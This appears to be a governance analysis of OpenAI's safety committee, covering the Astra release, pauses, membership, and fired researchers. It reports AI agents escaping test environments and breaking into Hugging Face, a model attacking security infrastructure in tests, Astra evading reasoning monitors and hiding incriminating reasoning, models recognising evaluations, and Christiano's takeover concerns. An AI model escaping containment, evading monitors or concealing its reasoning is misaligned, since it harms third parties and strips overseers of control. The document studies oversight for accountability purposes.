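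OpenAI imposed further restrictions over Astra. When it announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in the model, it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

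OpenAI reported that these measures delayed its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The delays and the extra computing would have given a company thinking only of its next launch a reason to do less.

But Astra's development never stopped completely, because work that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI never had to begin the full halt that the Preparedness Framework recommends for Critical models, because by the time it confirmed Astra's designation as Critical on 1 September, it had also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release.

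OpenAI presented all these pauses as the company's own decisions and didn't mention the committee in its posts of 7, 18 and 26 August. The committee could still have influenced the pauses, since it was receiving briefings on the new controls in the same weeks. If it asked for the two-week pause, that would be its most important known intervention, but it did little more than observe if it learned of the pause after executives had decided on it.

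### Who approved Astra

On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest training run would remain on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run two days later. On 1 September OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't describe what evidence it had gathered in those two days or who had judged it sufficient. The run was apparently for future versions of Astra, so the September release didn't depend on it. It is unclear whether the run produced GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor that OpenAI shelved a month later.

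Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the Critical designation to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, its test for a release. If OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommended the release and Altman or his designee approved it. The committee probably received at least a briefing, because OpenAI had promised in its *Update on safety and security practices* of September 2024 to brief it on every major release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

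Some press coverage gives the committee a larger role. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* described it as having "final authority" over the release of new models. This is true in that the committee can halt a release that executives have approved, but misleading if it means that the committee must approve every model, which OpenAI's published procedure doesn't require. The OpenAI Foundation described the committee more vaguely that month, writing that it "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI".

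If the committee was briefed and had the power to halt Astra's release, it let the release go ahead, whether or not it voted. Christiano can't have taken part as a member, because he joined six days later.

The committee would have had mixed evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of these tests, and Astra never tried.

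However, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Monitoring Astra's reasoning was one of the main safeguards that OpenAI had added after July. Before the release, Not For Private Gain had raised a rumour that Astra used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. The overview confirms that Astra was harder to monitor, but not that this technique was the cause.

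An independent committee's view would have been valuable on this choice, because the tests that made Astra look safer had limits. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It told readers to weigh the results alongside signs that the model could recognise when it was being tested. OpenAI published this advice six days after releasing Astra, though the committee may have had it before the release.

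### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

Not For Private Gain argued in September that OpenAI's disclosures "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable". It cited the June advice to let the test continue, the quick restart in July, and an OpenAI employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It did not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

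OpenAI concedes much of this. It has written that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response and that weaknesses in escalating them contributed to the incident. In its defence, the agents used previously unknown flaws, and the company had tested the environment beforehand. This made the size of the attack on Hugging Face harder to foresee, but not another escape, since the agents had already escaped in May and June.

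Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that safety experts saw the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If they were right, OpenAI should have had Critical safeguards working before the July tests. OpenAI designated only Astra as Critical, after separate evaluations. It described the research model behind most of the break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, but models of similar size can have quite different abilities.

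Not For Private Gain's other main complaint is that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need", without first updating the framework as promised. OpenAI can reply that it slowed down until the safeguards existed, which is what the framework is for. Its conduct after 20 July does look much better than its conduct before. But people who write rules during an emergency know which model the rules will apply to, which makes it harder to set a standard that the model might fail.

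This criticism applies to the committee even if nobody told it about the agents. The gap in the framework was public for 16 months before the August warning about Astra, and OpenAI had announced in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework. Members could have used public information to ask what would happen when a model became Critical. If they did ask, they didn't get the framework updated in time.

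### When the harm comes before a release

The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. It sells the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards that were left off in the test. In a later experiment, the standard ChatGPT set-up reduced a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A review of the product with its safeguards could have found it acceptably safe and still missed the danger it posed in testing.

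Such cases will probably become more common. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

The committee's wider powers were better suited to this problem. Before July, it could have used its authority under the California memorandum to require OpenAI to run its monitors on every cyber test, or to notify the committee whenever agents escaped. It could also have blocked Astra's release until OpenAI had secured the environments where the research model escaped. OpenAI secured them in the six weeks between disclosing the incident and releasing Astra, but there is no public evidence that the committee made this a condition of the release.

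Under OpenAI's new rules, on-call staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity that triggered them unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page lists as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

Restarting is slower, so a committee could reasonably have a say in it. OpenAI took two days to resume testing in July and several weeks to restart its largest run in August, so there was time for a meeting on both occasions. In its August plan, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart but didn't mention a role for the committee.

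## Does the committee have the people, knowledge and independence to use its power?

The committee now has five members. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are AI safety researchers with no vote on the company's board, while the other three are also directors of the company they oversee. All five do this work part-time, and OpenAI has announced no staff to help them. The committee was working under much the same conditions when it obtained its known delays, so it can evidently act on problems that executives bring to it, but it's harder to see how it would discover problems they had missed.

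### The five members

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any departures since it named four members in September 2024, and Christiano joined them on 9 September 2026.

| Member | Expertise | Other work | Commercial tie to OpenAI | Vote on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning, especially the safety and robustness of models | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon | None on the critics' list | No; observer |
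| Adam D'Angelo | Running a technology company | Chief executive of Quora | Quora is a major customer | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Cybersecurity and intelligence | Founded a national security institute at Vanderbilt University | None on the critics' list | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Corporate law, as Sony's former general counsel | Corporate director | None on the critics' list | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment and the testing of advanced models | Heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit; government adviser as of September | None announced; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | No; observer |

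The critics' list comes from Not For Private Gain, which listed commercial ties for six of the nonprofit's ten directors shortly before Christiano's appointment. D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the committee. Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, buys access to OpenAI's models, so he has a business interest in what OpenAI releases and when. But he has also opposed the chief executive. He was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and is the only one still on the board.

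The list may be incomplete. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI models, and OpenAI is an obvious potential customer.

Kolter's research includes automated ways of testing how robust a model is, according to OpenAI, so he is well placed to tell whether a test was too easy. Nakasone's background became more relevant once OpenAI's agents started breaking into other organisations' systems. Seligman, a former general counsel, should know how to word a requirement so that executives can't reinterpret it. Until September, though, the other members would have had no second expert to ask if Kolter and the company's researchers had disagreed on a technical question.

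### Three members with two jobs

D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were on both boards as of September 2026. In *Our structure*, OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. The company's directors learn about its plans early, and executives may accept a halt more readily from people who understand how it will affect the business.

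How independent the committee is depends partly on its voting rules, which OpenAI hasn't published. If a simple majority decides, Kolter used to need the votes of two of the three company directors to win. He and Christiano together now need only one, but the three directors can still outvote them.

The agreements with the attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so the company helps teach directors when to put the nonprofit first. Not For Private Gain also asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. This would matter mainly if the company contested a halt, because the committee would then need legal advice from someone who didn't also represent the company.

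The committee would probably need support from the rest of the nonprofit's board in such a dispute, and that board has more commercial ties than the committee does. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the financial company BNY, both OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. A long delay could affect all three companies' plans, though this doesn't mean the directors would vote against the committee.

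### Why Christiano joined

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later worked on testing advanced models for the US government.

In his personal statement, Christiano wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He also wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

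His concern starts with AI systems that can do AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would lead to still better systems, and he thinks this loop could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers currently train agents to maximize reward. An agent trained this way might learn to undermine human control and hide what it had done, because doing so earns reward. If developers reached superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before solving this problem, he expects people would permanently lose control of it.

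He put the risk of such a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these were subjective beliefs, not based on a precise model. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

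His estimate for the coming year probably rose, since he cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. But the two estimates may be closer than they look, because the November remark gives only an order of magnitude, and 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms.

Christiano also said in November that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He thought fixing the security could take six to 12 months. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the committee, and acknowledged that few people share his view.

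The committee could still take up the problem, because it oversees security as well as safety. Christiano would have to persuade at least two other members to get a majority for any requirement. It's also unclear whether the committee can stop research that isn't part of a planned release.

With him, the committee has two members who can question the company's researchers on technical grounds, and he is unlikely to be easily reassured. He also has some informal influence, because if he resigned in protest, the news would probably damage OpenAI more than a dissenting vote that stayed private.

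Some people who share Christiano's concerns expect OpenAI to influence him, rather than the other way around. A commenter on his statement, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such affiliations had historically led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave in "low-integrity ways". In his November interview, Christiano publicly called for a halt to work that OpenAI is doing, which is some evidence against this view. A better test will be whether he speaks as plainly about one of the committee's own decisions.

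### The second nonprofit-only director

The October 2025 agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least one nonprofit director, besides the committee's chair, who didn't also sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining the nonprofit's board and would be only a non-voting observer on the company's. OpenAI appears to have met the requirement about seven weeks early, although the announcement doesn't explicitly say that his appointment was meant to satisfy it.

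Unlike Kolter's, his observer role isn't guaranteed by the California memorandum, so OpenAI could presumably withdraw it without breaking the memorandum.

OpenAI also met the requirement in the way that changed the company's board least. *Our structure* had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit, which suggested that someone would leave the company's board. OpenAI instead recruited Christiano, which added an alignment expert but let D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all keep their votes on the company's board.

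### Whether he still works for the government

The OpenAI Foundation described Christiano in the present tense as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced AI models. That is good evidence that he held the post on 9 September, though it comes from the nonprofit, not the government, and doesn't show that he still held it in December. Patel's November introduction mentions only his earlier job as head of AI safety at the office's predecessor.

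A footnote to the announcement says that he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal applies to his work as a government adviser, so he can still review OpenAI's models for the committee. It should prevent him from helping the government assess a model he also oversees at OpenAI, but it also deprives the government of his expertise in evaluating other developers' models.

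The announcement doesn't mention whether Christiano still has any financial interest in OpenAI from his years as an employee. OpenAI could easily disclose this. Such an interest would matter more for him than for most directors because his main value to the committee is his independence.

### Staff, money and the support agreement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any such staff or a budget for the committee by early December.

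The nonprofit hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026. They included a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit was also looking for an executive director. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, came to lead its grants for AI resilience, which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. He has the technical knowledge to help the committee, but his announced job is making grants.

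In May, Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. This is stronger evidence than the lack of announcements. Not For Private Gain objected that his description left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. His answer was reasonable for a question about researchers, since a committee can oversee research without employing researchers. But it also means that, at least in May, the committee had no safety researchers at the nonprofit to check what the company told it.

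The company must also supply the nonprofit with people and resources under their unpublished services agreement. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this commitment because the nonprofit seemed to have too few people for the job. The rating is based on what outsiders can see, and the company may be lending the committee analysts without announcing it.

Analysts borrowed from OpenAI would help with routine work, such as summarising test results or checking that staff had carried out a promised fix. They would be less useful in a dispute, because they might have to tell the committee that a manager had underestimated a danger and then return to work for that manager.

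The nonprofit could afford to hire its own specialists. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten specialists at $1 million each would cost 1% of that. They could read test results throughout a model's development and follow up on security alerts between committee meetings. Committee members would then no longer have to rely on executives to choose what deserved their attention.

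The OpenAI staff the committee relies on have also been changing. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team that month, but told Constantin that separate research leaders now cover cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. These specialists may understand each area better, but if a danger falls between two areas, the committee depends on Jain or its own part-time members to notice it.

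### The letter from three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company described their conduct as a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

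Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. The following week they wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. They say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while staff were still working them out. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

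They also deny leaking information to the press about less monitorable AI designs. According to the letter, OpenAI never asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board.

The letter doesn't ask the committee to reinstate them. It makes three recommendations to OpenAI:

1. **Outside assessors.** OpenAI should keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR.
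2. **Monitorability.** It should not make changes that further reduce people's ability to monitor its most advanced models while it relies on that monitoring for safety.
3. **Open discussion.** It should publicly reaffirm that employees may raise concerns, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

The researchers also asked the committee to share the letter widely inside the company. It is unclear whether the committee shared it or replied to them. It could have done either privately, since the letter was partly about internal matters.

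Outsiders can't tell from the two accounts whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting sensitive information, and the committee benefits from that too, because executives will share less with it if they expect leaks. The three researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, but they gave specific details that OpenAI could disprove from its records if they were false.

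The effect on the committee depends only partly on who is right. Contact with safety staff is one of the few ways it gets information that hasn't passed through executives. An engineer who sees a worrying test result may hesitate to contact Kolter if three colleagues have just lost their jobs over how they handled information and nobody is sure what is allowed. The committee could reduce that fear by telling employees exactly what they may share with its members and asking OpenAI to guarantee that they won't be punished for sharing it.

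OpenAI has since acted on the first recommendation by starting its embedded assessments in November. The protocols for these assessments also cover discussions with employees and how disputes are handled. Altman had promised evaluators this kind of access in September, before the dismissals, so the letter may have had little influence on OpenAI's decision.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty House Democrats also took up the dismissals, asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed. That condition suggests they didn't consider the committee independent enough.

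### Whether the delays answer the critics

Tyler Whitmer, who signed Not For Private Gain's review, has long worried that the committee might lack the will to use its powers. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, he called this a problem of "intestinal fortitude". He was talking about the original four members, whom he described as volunteers under heavy commercial pressure from the company and its investors.

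Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that divided loyalties and a lack of staff didn't prevent the committee from acting. He said it formally asked for two delays and met no pushback. It had only four members at the time, and three of them were company directors. Christiano, who has now dealt with the other members directly, wrote when he joined that he was encouraged by how seriously they took the risks.

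The committee needs less capacity to delay a model than to find a hidden problem. When staff present a model for review, the members have test results and a launch date. Kolter can ask for another experiment without any staff of his own. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the warnings were scattered among several groups of staff, and there was no upcoming launch to prompt someone to put them together for the committee.

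Christiano told Patel in November that risk assessment and governance were "probably not mature enough" to notice when things start to go wrong. He was speaking about AI developers in general, but he had been on OpenAI's committee for two months. More courage among the committee's members wouldn't solve that problem, but a few full-time investigators with direct access to OpenAI's incident reports might, provided they worked for the nonprofit and could take their findings straight to Kolter.
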